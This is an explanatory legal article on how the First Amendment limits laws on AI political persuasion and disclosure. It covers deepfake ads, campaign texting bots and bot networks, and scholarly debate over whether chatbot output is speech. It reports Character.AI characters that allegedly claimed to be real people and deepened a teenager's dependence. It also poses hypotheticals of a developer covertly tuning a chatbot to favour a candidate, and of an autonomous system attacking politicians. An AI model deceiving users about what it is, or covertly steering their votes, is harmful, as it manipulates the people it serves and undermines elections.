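# Constitutional Limits on Regulating AI Political Persuasion and Requiring Its Disclosure

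## What is being regulated and how courts review speech laws

AI political persuasion is the use of an AI system to change someone's vote or political view. The system may generate an advertisement, hold a conversation or run accounts that post on their own. Governments have begun to restrict such persuasion or require notices about it, but constitutions limit these laws because it consists largely of speech. In the United States, the First Amendment bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech". In the European Union, European rights law applies a proportionality test, under which a restriction must rest on law, pursue a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

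US states have done most of the legislating. By June 2026, more than 30 had passed laws covering AI-generated media in political advertising, while federal law had no equivalent, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The most common kind of state law requires a label on deepfakes, which are realistic computer-made or computer-altered audio, images or video showing something that did not happen.

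### Four kinds of AI political persuasion

Most legislators have generated campaign videos in mind when they regulate AI political persuasion. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in the 2026 Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI videos mocking Talarico, which PolitiFact described as lifelike pictures of events that were not real. Campaigns also use AI for routine tasks, such as replacing stock footage of a handshake, and a statute aimed at "AI-generated ads" covers those uses too. A campaign could also show a generated candidate reading the real candidate's own writing in a scene that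 never happened. The person who makes a video is not always the one who puts it to political use. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (FiftyPlusOne) reports that fans, not the campaign, made many of the AI videos that helped Spencer Pratt's candidacy in the 2026 California primaries, and that Pratt then shared them.

A chatbot that argues with a voter works differently because nobody writes its replies in advance. Several vendors now train bots to text voters in a candidate's voice. In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter answers, according to a Republican strategist in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). One vendor, Vector Political, reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July 2026. It said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts,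 or between one in 200 and one in 50 of the people contacted. The bots also record what each voter wants, for use in later messages. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the chatbots even though he told reporters for CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI."

In these cases the campaign is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the company that built the underlying model is the developer. If a voter instead asks a general-purpose assistant whom to vote for, no campaign is responsible for the answer, and the only parties a regulator could hold responsible are the developer and the voter.

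Networks of automated accounts create the appearance of many people. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), quoting Bloomberg, reports that in autumn 2026 Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of AI-fabricated clips on X in which actors and musicians seemed to attack Democrats, without having the bots argue with anyone. X announced in August that it had found 200,000 Chinese bots, of which only about 200 posted against AI data centers (Moon, 2026, *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*). Outsiders often cannot tell who or what runs an account. Analysts at the firm Graphika linked accounts posing as American voters to a Chinese influence campaign known as Spamouflage, but they could not determine whether one account with more than 200,000 followers had been hijacked or sold by its owner (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage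 accounts posing as US voters on X*).

The last kind is text that an AI system drafts and a person signs, such as a speech, a fundraising email, or a letter to a newspaper. More than half of campaign consultants use AI regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne, though that figure covers all uses, not just drafting. The signer reads the words and adopts them, much as a candidate adopts a speechwriter's. Readers usually can't tell that AI was involved. Few legislators set out to regulate such text, but a loosely worded definition of "AI-generated content" will include it.

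### The scale in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads. These figures come from the journalism institute Poynter and are cited in Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The total is still modest compared with the roughly $463 million that the two sides together spent on advertising in Senate races alone in the two weeks to October 11, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

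That project, a research group that tracks political advertising, also produced the best-known figure on labelling. It counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI up to October 11, backed by $137 million, and more than 70% did not disclose the AI, Rogelberg reported. Lawyers on both sides will quote this figure, but it does not measure deception, because the 220 videos include the handshakes as well as the fabricated speeches. An unlabelled video was also not necessarily unlawful, since no federal rule required a notice.

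*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) found AI ads by following news reports, watching for AI visuals and searching for ads that already carried an AI label. It calls its count an underestimate. Searching for labels finds labelled ads most easily, so the true share of AI ads without a label was probably higher than 70%.

### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment restrains only government. Its text mentions only Congress, but the Supreme Court has long applied it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. A person who complains of a violation must point to something that government did, a requirement lawyers call state action. The Court restated this rule in Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), which concerned a private operator of public-access television channels.

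X can therefore delete 200,000 bots, and an AI developer can forbid campaigns to use its model, without raising a First Amendment question. Private companies more often claim First Amendment rights themselves. A platform or developer that objects to a state's labelling rule may sue the state, and companies are the plaintiffs in many of the cases in this field.

Government officials cannot get around the First Amendment by coercing a private company into suppressing speech for them, as the Supreme Court held in National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). A statute that leaves enforcement to private lawsuits, such as one that lets a candidate sue the maker of a deepfake, still counts as state action because a court applies the state's law. The Court established this in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), a defamation case.

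### Banning speech, compelling it and looking at what it says

A law can burden speech by forbidding it, such as by banning deepfakes of candidates near an election, or by compelling it, such as by requiring a "made with AI" label on an ad or the publication of a report. Legislators tend to consider compelled speech the milder option, and such requirements are usually easier to defend. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts nonetheless usually treat a law that dictates a particular statement as one that regulates content.

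A content-based law is one that applies because of what speech says. The usual illustration is Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), in which an Arizona town had set different size and time limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs directing people to events. An official had to sort the signs by message to know which limit applied. A viewpoint-based law goes further and favours one side of a debate. Applied to AI persuasion, the distinctions run like this:

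- A cap on how many automated texts any sender may send in an hour, whatever the texts say, is content-neutral. Courts review such laws under a middling test of their own.
- A ban on AI-generated videos about candidates is content-based, since the same software may depict a singer or a car.
- A ban on AI-generated videos that ridicule people in office is viewpoint-based, and almost certainly doomed.

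Uneven effects do not by themselves make a law content-based or viewpoint-based. In McCullen v. Coakley (2014), the Supreme Court declined to treat a Massachusetts law as content-based merely because it mostly affected speech about abortion. A labelling rule would have applied mainly to Republican advertisers in 2026, but that fact alone would not make it unconstitutional. A challenger would still use it to argue that the legislature was targeting one party.

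### The four tests

After classifying the law, a court picks a test, which sets how important the government's aim must be and how closely the law must fit that aim.

| Test | What the government must prove | Who tends to win | Standard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to serve it | The challenger; few laws survive | Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015): the Court struck down the sign rules |
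| Exacting scrutiny, for election disclosure | A substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest, and narrow tailoring | Usually the government, when the rule tells voters who paid for an ad | Citizens United v. FEC (2010): the Court upheld disclaimer and reporting duties for election-time ads |
| Intermediate scrutiny, for most limits on commercial speech | A substantial interest, directly advanced, with no more restriction than necessary | Either side | Central Hudson (1980): the Court struck down New York's ban on a utility's promotional advertising |
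| Zauderer review, for compelled commercial disclosures | That the required statement is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to the government's interest and not unduly burdensome | The government, where the test applies | Zauderer (1985): the Court upheld a duty on lawyers to mention costs that clients might owe |

Commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction or is closely tied to one, such as advertising and product information. An ad for a candidate does not sell anything in that sense, so the two lenient tests at the bottom of the table do not naturally fit it. They are more relevant to a developer's statements about its own product.

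The choice of test often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that the same disclosure requirement can have very different chances of surviving depending on how a judge classifies it, and that the boundaries between categories have become less predictable since 2018. A state defending an AI label will therefore spend much of its brief arguing for exacting rather than strict scrutiny before it discusses deepfakes.

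### Kinds of challenge and what an early ruling decides

A speaker does not have to wait for a fine or prosecution to challenge a speech law. In Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus (2014), the Supreme Court allowed advocacy groups to sue over an Ohio law against false campaign statements because they faced a credible threat of enforcement.

A plaintiff can challenge a speech law as applied or on its face. An as-applied challenge targets the law's use against one party. A satirist might argue that a label requirement ruins a parody, win, and leave the statute standing for everyone else. A facial challenge claims that the law is invalid in general. In speech cases, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. The court has to work out every kind of speaker and message the statute covers, decide which applications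 violate the First Amendment, and compare the two groups. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws on social media, the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not done this work. A statute that defines the speech it covers narrowly gives a facial challenger fewer unconstitutional applications to cite.

Most rulings on AI election laws come early in a case, when the plaintiff requests a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the case proceeds. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win and to suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an order. In speech cases, the likelihood of winning usually decides the outcome, because courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm. The government has the same burden of justifying the law as it would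 at trial, often with far less time to gather evidence.

In ruling on a preliminary injunction, a judge predicts who will win but does not decide the case. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026 to block it, so the law stayed in force. Yet Bernal thought it too early to decide whether the summaries demanded more than necessary, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount. As of June 2026, xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The March ruling did not hold that the law is constitutional, and an order granting an injunction would not be a final defeat for the state. An injunction may also protect only the people who sued, since the Supreme Court curbed nationwide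 orders in Trump v. CASA (2025). In election cases, a preliminary ruling issued in October may be the only one that matters before the vote.

### The order of a court's questions

Suppose a state required a label on every AI-generated video of a candidate, and a campaign that had run an ad like the crayon ad sued to stop enforcement. A court would consider the issues in roughly this order.

1. Is there protected speech? Political advertising sits at the centre of the First Amendment, and falsehood alone does not remove protection. Fraud and defamation do fall outside it.
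2. Whose speech is it? The campaign approved the ad and published it, so the answer is easy here. It is much harder for a chatbot's reply that no person read before the voter did.
3. What does the law do to the speech? It compels a statement, and it applies only to videos of candidates, which makes it content-based.
4. Which test applies? The state will call the label an election disclosure and ask for exacting scrutiny. The campaign will ask for strict scrutiny.
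5. Does the evidence meet the test? The state must show a real problem and a rule that helps with it.

On the last question, the 2026 record supports the state's case less than the spending totals suggest. Talarico, among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Texas seat, and Javaid (2026) carried the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. One victory proves little, since a candidate can win and still lose votes to a fabrication. Travis Ridout, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, raised a bigger problem for the state when he told Rogelberg that voters may absorb the misinformation in an ad even when they recognise it as AI. If Ridout is right, the harm is real, but a label that tells voters only what they have already noticed may do little to prevent it.

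## Deciding whether an AI's political message has a protected speaker

It is hardest to say whose speech a law restricts when a chatbot answers a voter directly. Suppose a voter asks a general-purpose chatbot whom to support in a Senate race, and it recommends a candidate named Rivera. No campaign was involved, and nobody at the developer chose Rivera or considered the race. The state then bans chatbots from recommending candidates, and the developer sues.

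Several legal scholars contend that a chatbot's recommendation is nobody's speech. If a court agreed, the developer's own First Amendment claim would fail before the judge reached strict or exacting scrutiny, and the state would have much more freedom to regulate what chatbots tell voters. The scholars rely on different premises, which matters once a developer has taken a political side.

### The case that no one speaks

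Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, starts from the premise that the First Amendment protects words as speech only when they communicate something from a person who holds First Amendment rights. He then considers everyone who might be that person and argues that none of them is.

1. The developer. Someone speaks through software when she has a message and works to make the software convey it. The designer of Papers, Please, a video game that puts the player in the job of a border guard under a totalitarian regime, did exactly that. Developers of general-purpose models want a system that can discuss anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, and it is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI had a message on the subject.
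2. The user. People prompt a chatbot to get something they did not already have. If Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine, the haiku is Betty's. A user does make the words her own if she later adopts them, for example by posting them.
3. The model. The Constitution leaves out many beings that can talk. In Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), the Supreme Court held that a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out of the country had no constitutional right of his own to come and speak. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear the free-speech claim of a talking cat.
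4. The company. A corporation's speech rights come from the people who make it up, so it cannot claim protection for words that none of those people spoke.

Salib concludes that any remaining protection is indirect. It comes from people's interest in hearing the output or using it to produce their own speech, and he considers both much weaker than a right to speak. He wrote with safety laws in mind, such as limits on models that would explain how to make a chemical weapon. The same reasoning covers a chatbot's opinions about candidates, where it gives the government a more troubling power because the officials who write the rule also run for election.

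Austin and Levy (2025) argue in *Speech Certainty* that words count as speech only if the speaker knows what he is saying when he says it. They cite nine founding-era dictionaries, seven of which give some version of "articulate utterance" as the main meaning of speech. They add that the founders communicated by talk, handwriting and print, which leave a speaker in no doubt about what he said. The founders' contemporaries did have dice games that composed music, but Austin and Levy count the results as the inventor's speech because he wrote the rules. This history shows that the founders had little experience of uncertain speech, but not whether they would have excluded it.

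The next premise is that a programmer cannot know what a machine learning system will produce. In ordinary software, she writes the rules that the machine carries out. In machine learning, she supplies examples, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the system's numerical settings until its output fits them. She did not write the resulting rules and cannot fully explain them. On this view, the output is not her speech because she could not know it in advance. Nobody else knew it either, so there is no speech at all for a listener to claim a right to hear.

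Austin and Levy imagine websites meant to accept only photographs of plums. One programmer publishes any image that is at least 70% purple, a rule that lets in something other than a plum 22% of the time. Another trains a model that is wrong only 12% of the time. Austin and Levy treat the first site as protected speech and the second as no speech, although the trained model comes closer to what its owner wanted. They reason that the first programmer can trace every mistake to her own instruction. But protection then depends on how the software works internally, regardless of what the public sees.

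Moses (2026) reaches a similar result more simply in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*. He argues that model output is unprotected when the model generates it because it is not human, and the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech "absent some connection to a user or receiver". The voter who asked about the Senate race is such a receiver, so Moses's rule settles less of the case than it first appears to.

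*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison 2025) argues that the First Amendment protects a message only if someone intended it. It protects a black armband because the wearer means something by it, but not a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor. On this view, models cannot intend anything because they lack sentience and self-awareness. Developers have intentions, but not about any particular reply. They train models to answer a wide range of prompts, cannot foresee individual answers and often disclaim them, as Google does when it tells users that Gemini's suggestions do not represent its views. If nobody intended the message, the paper concludes, it is not speech and the user has no right to receive it.

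Some of their supporting remarks are now outdated, such as the observation that calculators solve mathematical problems better than models do. The legal argument does not depend on them, since a system could be excellent at mathematics and still mean nothing by what it prints. The requirement of sentience is less well supported. Courts have had little reason to test for it because the speakers before them have been people or groups of people.

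### Replies on the speaker's side

In *Siri-ously?* (2016), Toni Massaro and Helen Norton imagined computer speakers so independent that their speech could not be attributed to a human creator, and found "surprisingly few barriers" in existing doctrine to protecting them. They reasoned from the purposes of free speech, arguing that machine speakers could enrich democratic culture and help people find the truth, and that a sufficiently advanced machine might have autonomy worth respecting. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) traces their position to the courts' growing attention to listeners and to a desire to limit government suppression.

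Salib answers that everything Massaro and Norton claim for machines is also true of Belgians, who have no First Amendment rights while in Belgium. He also asks whether a model that gained rights because it can take part in self-government would get a vote, and whether each copy would get one. Salib has the stronger argument about who holds rights today, but he does not answer the part of their case that is based on listeners, and he accepts a version of it himself.

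Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, calls the search for a human speaker a "side quest". He points out that courts protect corporate, anonymous and fictional speech, and that in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) the Supreme Court protected video games whose events depend on the player. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) likewise treats the speaker's nonhuman character as irrelevant, since corporate speech is protected. These precedents help the developer less than they seem to, because people wrote the anonymous pamphlets and designed the games, while no person chose what the reply would say in the Senate example.

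Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), who are sympathetic to protecting AI output, write in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that it may be hard to decide whether a developer's rights extend to output that no human involved could predict. They suggest that courts may never need to decide this, because AI users have First Amendment rights of their own.

Others treat the model as a tool. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the model's text is probably protected because it amplifies human speech, but that this does not make the model itself a speaker. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, similarly argues that restrictions on AI may raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers or listeners. The tool theory works well for a volunteer who has a chatbot draft a letter for Rivera and then signs it, but badly for a voter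 who asks a chatbot an open question, since she is not telling anyone to vote for Rivera.

### Training and tuning as editorial judgement

The most ambitious reply is that the developer itself is the speaker. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology policy group TechFreedom, compares the developer to a newspaper editor. The developer selects the text a model learns from, then tunes the model, typically by having people rate sample answers and adjusting the model towards the answers they prefer. It also sets guardrails, which limit what the model will say. Barthold considers each of these an expressive choice and warns that if the law ignored them, government could dictate what models must say and what they may not say.

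Barthold's best evidence is Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. The public blamed Google, and the company paused the feature. Barthold argues that people objected because they understood that the pictures reflected choices Google controlled. The episode does show that a developer controls a model's tendencies. But the public's blame does not show that Google was saying anything about Vikings, because people also blame manufacturers for faulty brakes.

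Salib would distinguish teaching a speaker from saying what it later says. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says that she loves Aunt Jennifer, the mother, who cannot stand Jennifer, has not said so. He allows that tuning may be expressive, as when a rater marks an answer down because she thinks its opinion is wrong. But the rater may also be doing quality control, like an assembly-line worker who rejects a defective part. Volokh and colleagues note that many decisions, including hiring, influence what a company says, and presumably the First Amendment does not protect all of them.

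The developer in the Senate example did make one relevant choice, which was to let the chatbot answer questions about voting instead of making it refuse. The state's ban overrides that choice. The developer's strongest claim is therefore that it chose to offer candid answers to political questions, whichever candidate they helped. Barthold supports this claim with Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston (1995), in which the Supreme Court let the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade exclude one group although they had admitted others with little scrutiny. He argues that the organisers would have had the same protection if they had let everyone march. That reading helps the developer, although the marchers in Boston were people with their own messages.

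Barthold also objects to any test that requires a human choice behind each output. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, yet the First Amendment covers his paintings. But Pollock saw each canvas before he showed it, while a chatbot's developer does not see its reply before the voter does.

### Moody v. NetChoice and Justice Barrett's question

The developer's claim relies heavily on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back without a final ruling on either law, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds such as Facebook's. A platform that selects, ranks, labels and removes posts under its own standards creates an expressive product, as a newspaper editor does, even though other people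 wrote the posts. The government may not force it to carry a different mix to correct what officials consider an imbalance.

As Barthold acknowledges, the opinion's guidance was not strictly necessary to the result, though a majority joined it to steer the lower courts. Austin and Levy stress that the Court tied its remarks to the record before it, and they expect fuller evidence about machine learning to undo them. The majority also did not address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online, regardless of the platform's own content standards. A chatbot that asks a voter for her views and names the closest candidate looks rather like such a feed, because the voter's input largely determines the answer.

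Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about the link between people and algorithms. If people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects their judgement even if nobody reviews the individual deletions. She asked, but did not answer, whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to work out what is hateful.

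Her doubt applies more strongly to the chatbot's recommendation of Rivera, because the owners in her example at least told the tool what kind of material they disliked, while the developer told the chatbot nothing about the race.

Lower courts have treated Justice Barrett's question as something closer to a rule. Barthold, who thinks they have misread her, lists three decisions from 2025: a North Carolina ruling in a state case against TikTok, a Florida federal court's refusal at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to treat a chatbot's output as speech, and the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. In *Bonta*, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, sought a preliminary injunction against SB 976, a California law that bars platforms from showing minors feeds built from their personal information unless a parent consents.

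The district judge left the restriction on feeds in force. He doubted that an algorithm is expressive if it responds solely to users' behaviour, a category the Moody majority had not addressed. On September 9, 2025, the Ninth Circuit affirmed that part of his decision. The panel held that some personalised feeds may be expressive, but that whether a given feed is expressive depends on its facts, and that NetChoice had not shown that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. It also held that NetChoice could not challenge the restriction on its members' behalf without more information and the members' participation.

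NetChoice did win on a rule that hid like counts from minors by default, which the panel found content-based and likely to fail strict scrutiny. The 2025 opinion settled only the preliminary injunction. A further ruling followed in August 2026, so a lawyer citing the earlier opinion needs to check it against the later one.

Under the 2025 opinion, an AI developer that claims editorial judgement must prove it. The developer should expect to litigate in its own name and explain how its data, ratings and instructions shaped the model's political answers. Many developers would rather keep that information secret, and a trade association cannot easily supply it for them.

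### When the developer has taken a side

In a second version of the case, the only change is that the developer wants Rivera to win and tunes the model until it recommends her to most voters who ask. The premises of each view point to a result in both versions, though no court has adopted these results as holdings.

| View | Nobody at the developer chose Rivera | The developer tuned the model to favour Rivera |
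|---|---|---|
| Salib | No protected speaker | Arguably the developer's speech, on his own test |
| Austin and Levy | Not speech | Still not speech |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Not speech | Possibly the developer's speech |
| Massaro and Norton | Possibly protected, for its value to voters | The same |
| Volokh and colleagues | Hard to call the developer's speech | Easier, since the developer foresaw the message |
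| Barthold | The developer's protected editorial product | The same, with stronger evidence |
| Justice Barrett's concurrence | Open, with reason for doubt | Probably protected |

Atkinson and colleagues concede in a footnote that output may be speech when a developer directs a model to produce a particular message, although an insignificant filter would not be enough. They also set aside developers who deliberately tune a model to do harm. Their argument concerns ordinary, undirected models, so it gives a state little help against a company that directs its model to favor a candidate.

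It is harder to tell which side Salib's argument supports. He doubts that tuning can make a general model convey a single message, because a model with Buddhist values will still discuss the Beatles and the weather, and its maker's message gets lost among the other topics. That argument is persuasive if a court looks at everything the model produces. But the state's ban covers only answers about whom to vote for, and for those answers the developer chose a message and worked to make the software deliver it. Salib himself says the same effort makes an automated account that reposts praise of Donald Trump its creator's speech.

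On Austin and Levy's view, even this developer is not speaking, because however partisan its aim, it cannot be certain what its tuned model will say. The model will sometimes recommend Rivera's opponent, and the developer cannot say when or why. If the developer had instead written a few lines of ordinary code that answered every such question with "Vote for Rivera", it would be speaking. A court is unlikely to accept that a company's constitutional protection depends on which software it uses to urge the same vote on the same person. Justice Barrett's example of protected judgement, in which people choose a political target and an algorithm carries out their choice, firmly supports the opposite view.

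Most of these views therefore protect the partisan developer at least as well as the indifferent one, and several protect it better. This is awkward for a legislature worried about covert bias, because the state's argument that no one is speaking is stronger when a chatbot comes to favour Rivera by accident than when a company has set out to elect her. If a court found that the developer was speaking, the law could still survive, but the state would need evidence and a well-fitted rule to satisfy the relevant test.

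To claim a model's political recommendation as its own speech, a developer would have to drop the standard disclaimer that the model's answers do not represent the developer's views. It would also have more trouble denying responsibility when an answer defamed someone.

A harder case falls between the two versions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist whose copyright claim for a machine-made picture failed in court, gives an AI system the goal to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system picks the targets, writes the posts and chooses where to publish them. A state bans autonomous AI electioneering, and Thaler sues. The Institute asks whether courts could borrow from copyright law, which requires a human author. The US Copyright Office has reasoned, much as Salib does, that a person who merely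 prompts a system does not write what it produces.

Copyright is an imperfect guide because it rewards people for creating words, while the First Amendment also protects people who spread words that others created. A candidate keeps her rights when she reads out a speechwriter's draft. Thaler resembles a client who chooses a cause and leaves the rest to an advertising agency. Although he did not choose the words, he chose the side and set out to have the attacks published, which gives him a better claim to be the speaker than a developer whose chatbot happened to favour Rivera.

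## Adding the rights of listeners and deployers

A state's rule can face a demanding First Amendment test even if a court finds that nobody at the developer spoke and the developer has no claim. A voter who reads a chatbot's answer about a Senate race has First Amendment rights of her own, as does a campaign that deploys a chatbot. Either set of rights can trigger that test.

### The right to receive

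Listener rights, the constitutional right to receive information and ideas, grew partly out of cases in which the speaker was abroad or had a doubtful claim. Under the federal statute in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the post office held unsealed foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the statute down because it required people to perform an official act before they could read their mail. Justice William Brennan added that the addressees would have struggled if they had relied on the senders' rights, since the senders were foreign governments. Dobson Santiago (2026) concludes from this in *The Listener's First Amendment* that a reader can have a claim even when the speaker has none.

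In Kleindienst v. Mandel, American professors argued that they had a right to hear in person a Belgian Marxist they had invited to speak, whom the government had barred from the country. The Supreme Court accepted that the case involved their First Amendment rights and was reluctant to say that his books and recordings were an adequate substitute. It still ruled for the government, because Congress had given the executive broad power over who enters the country and officials had offered a legitimate reason for keeping him out. A state regulating chatbots cannot rely on that power.

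Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council (1976) is usually cited for the rights of listeners within the country. Consumers challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices and won, although no pharmacist was a plaintiff. The Court thought that a customer might care more about prices than about the day's most urgent political debate. But it also wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker", the passage in the opinion that most helps the state in a chatbot case.

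Kate Crawford, whose Knight First Amendment Institute essay imagined Thaler's electioneering machine, argues that the listener cases all involved human speakers cut off from human audiences. People may enjoy whale song without having a constitutional right to it, and one court has rejected a claimed right to listen to captive macaques. Dobson Santiago would have courts ask only whether what reached the reader had meaning, which a judge can tell from the words. A reply comparing Rivera's tax plan with her opponent's passes that test, but whale song does not.

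The Supreme Court has never applied listener rights to words that no person chose, so a state could rely on Crawford's distinction. But if voters had no right to receive a chatbot's answers, a legislature could forbid chatbots to criticise the governor while letting them praise him, and a court that found no speaker would have no free-speech ground for stopping it. Most judges would try hard to avoid that result, and recognising the voter's right to receive the answers is the most readily available way to do so.

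The theory needs a limit, because nearly every rule about a chatbot affects what somebody reads. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court used similar reasoning to strike down a Vermont law on the sale of doctors' prescribing records. Dobson Santiago proposes that the First Amendment should cover what a system communicates but not how it operates, and concedes that the two can be the same in a chatbot. A cap on how many texts a campaign bot sends in an hour concerns operation. An official could enforce a ban on "emotionally manipulative" political replies only by reading and judging the replies, even though the ban sounds like a design rule.

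### When a company may raise its users' rights

Listeners cannot sue just because they want more speech to exist. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), social media users and two states sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove other people's posts. The Supreme Court called the claimed right to listen "startlingly broad" and required a specific link between the listener and a speaker whom the government had silenced. Crawford concludes that a general right to listen to AI would fail for the same reason. A voter whose question about Rivera was refused because of the state's ban is much better placed to sue, since she can identify the answer she was denied.

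The developer will usually bring the case. A fine injures it directly, so it needs only the court's permission to assert its users' rights. Courts normally require a close relationship with the users and some obstacle to their suing for themselves, but they relax both conditions for sellers. In Craig v. Boren (1976), a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law on behalf of young men who could not buy from her. Clay Calvert notes in an article for AEI, a Washington think tank, that judges in two recent technology cases, one about a chatbot, let companies assert their users' rights.

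A developer can rely less on voters' rights when it challenges a labeling requirement, because voters might want the information on the label. In Elk Grove Unified School District v. Newdow (2004), the Supreme Court refused to decide a father's claim because his interests might conflict with those of the daughter he claimed to represent. A state could make the same objection to the developer's claim.

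### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was one of the first judicial opinions on the status of chatbot output. It concerned Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or therapists. According to the complaint, whose allegations the judge had to accept as true at that stage of the case, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using the app in April 2023, mostly to talk to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Within months he became dependent on it, wrote that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the characters, and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Days later he found it, exchanged messages with the character and died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the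 company, its two founders and Google for negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss every claim, arguing that the app's users had a right to receive the characters' words. On May 21, 2025, Judge Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, comparing it to the beer vendor in Craig. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", so the users' right to receive speech gave no ground for dismissal.

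The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, and pointed out that courts protect both. Judge Conway replied that they had to explain how the output of the large language model (LLM) behind the chatbots resembled protected media, and had never said why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did not adopt Garcia's argument that speech requires an intention to convey a particular message, because that test was made for conduct such as flag burning. But she held that words, too, must be expressive. She applied Justice Barrett's question about an AI tool told to remove "hateful" content, and found Character.AI's output closer to that example than to an algorithm carrying out its owners' choice.

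The judge's refusal applied only "at this stage", so she could have reached the opposite answer after seeing evidence. Dobson Santiago criticises her for accepting that the users' rights were at issue and then asking a question about the producer. Justice Barrett was asking whether a platform's owners had made a choice, which does not settle whether a reader received ideas. The criticism is sound, and it makes *Garcia* weak authority against a voter who sues in her own name.

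Judge Conway also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike stutters, and not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) rejects this distinction because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said, and he would apply strict scrutiny. If courts keep the distinction, it will help defend some political rules more than others. Many of the characters allegedly insisted that they were real people. A legislature could plausibly call the same behaviour in a campaign bot a design defect, but it could not say that of a recommendation to vote for Rivera.

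The company sought permission to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE. No appeals court ruled. On January 7, 2026, the parties told the judge that they had settled, and she closed the case, according to a district court order from that June. AFP reported in *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) that related settlements covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Judge Conway's opinion therefore stands, but as a trial court opinion it does not bind other courts.

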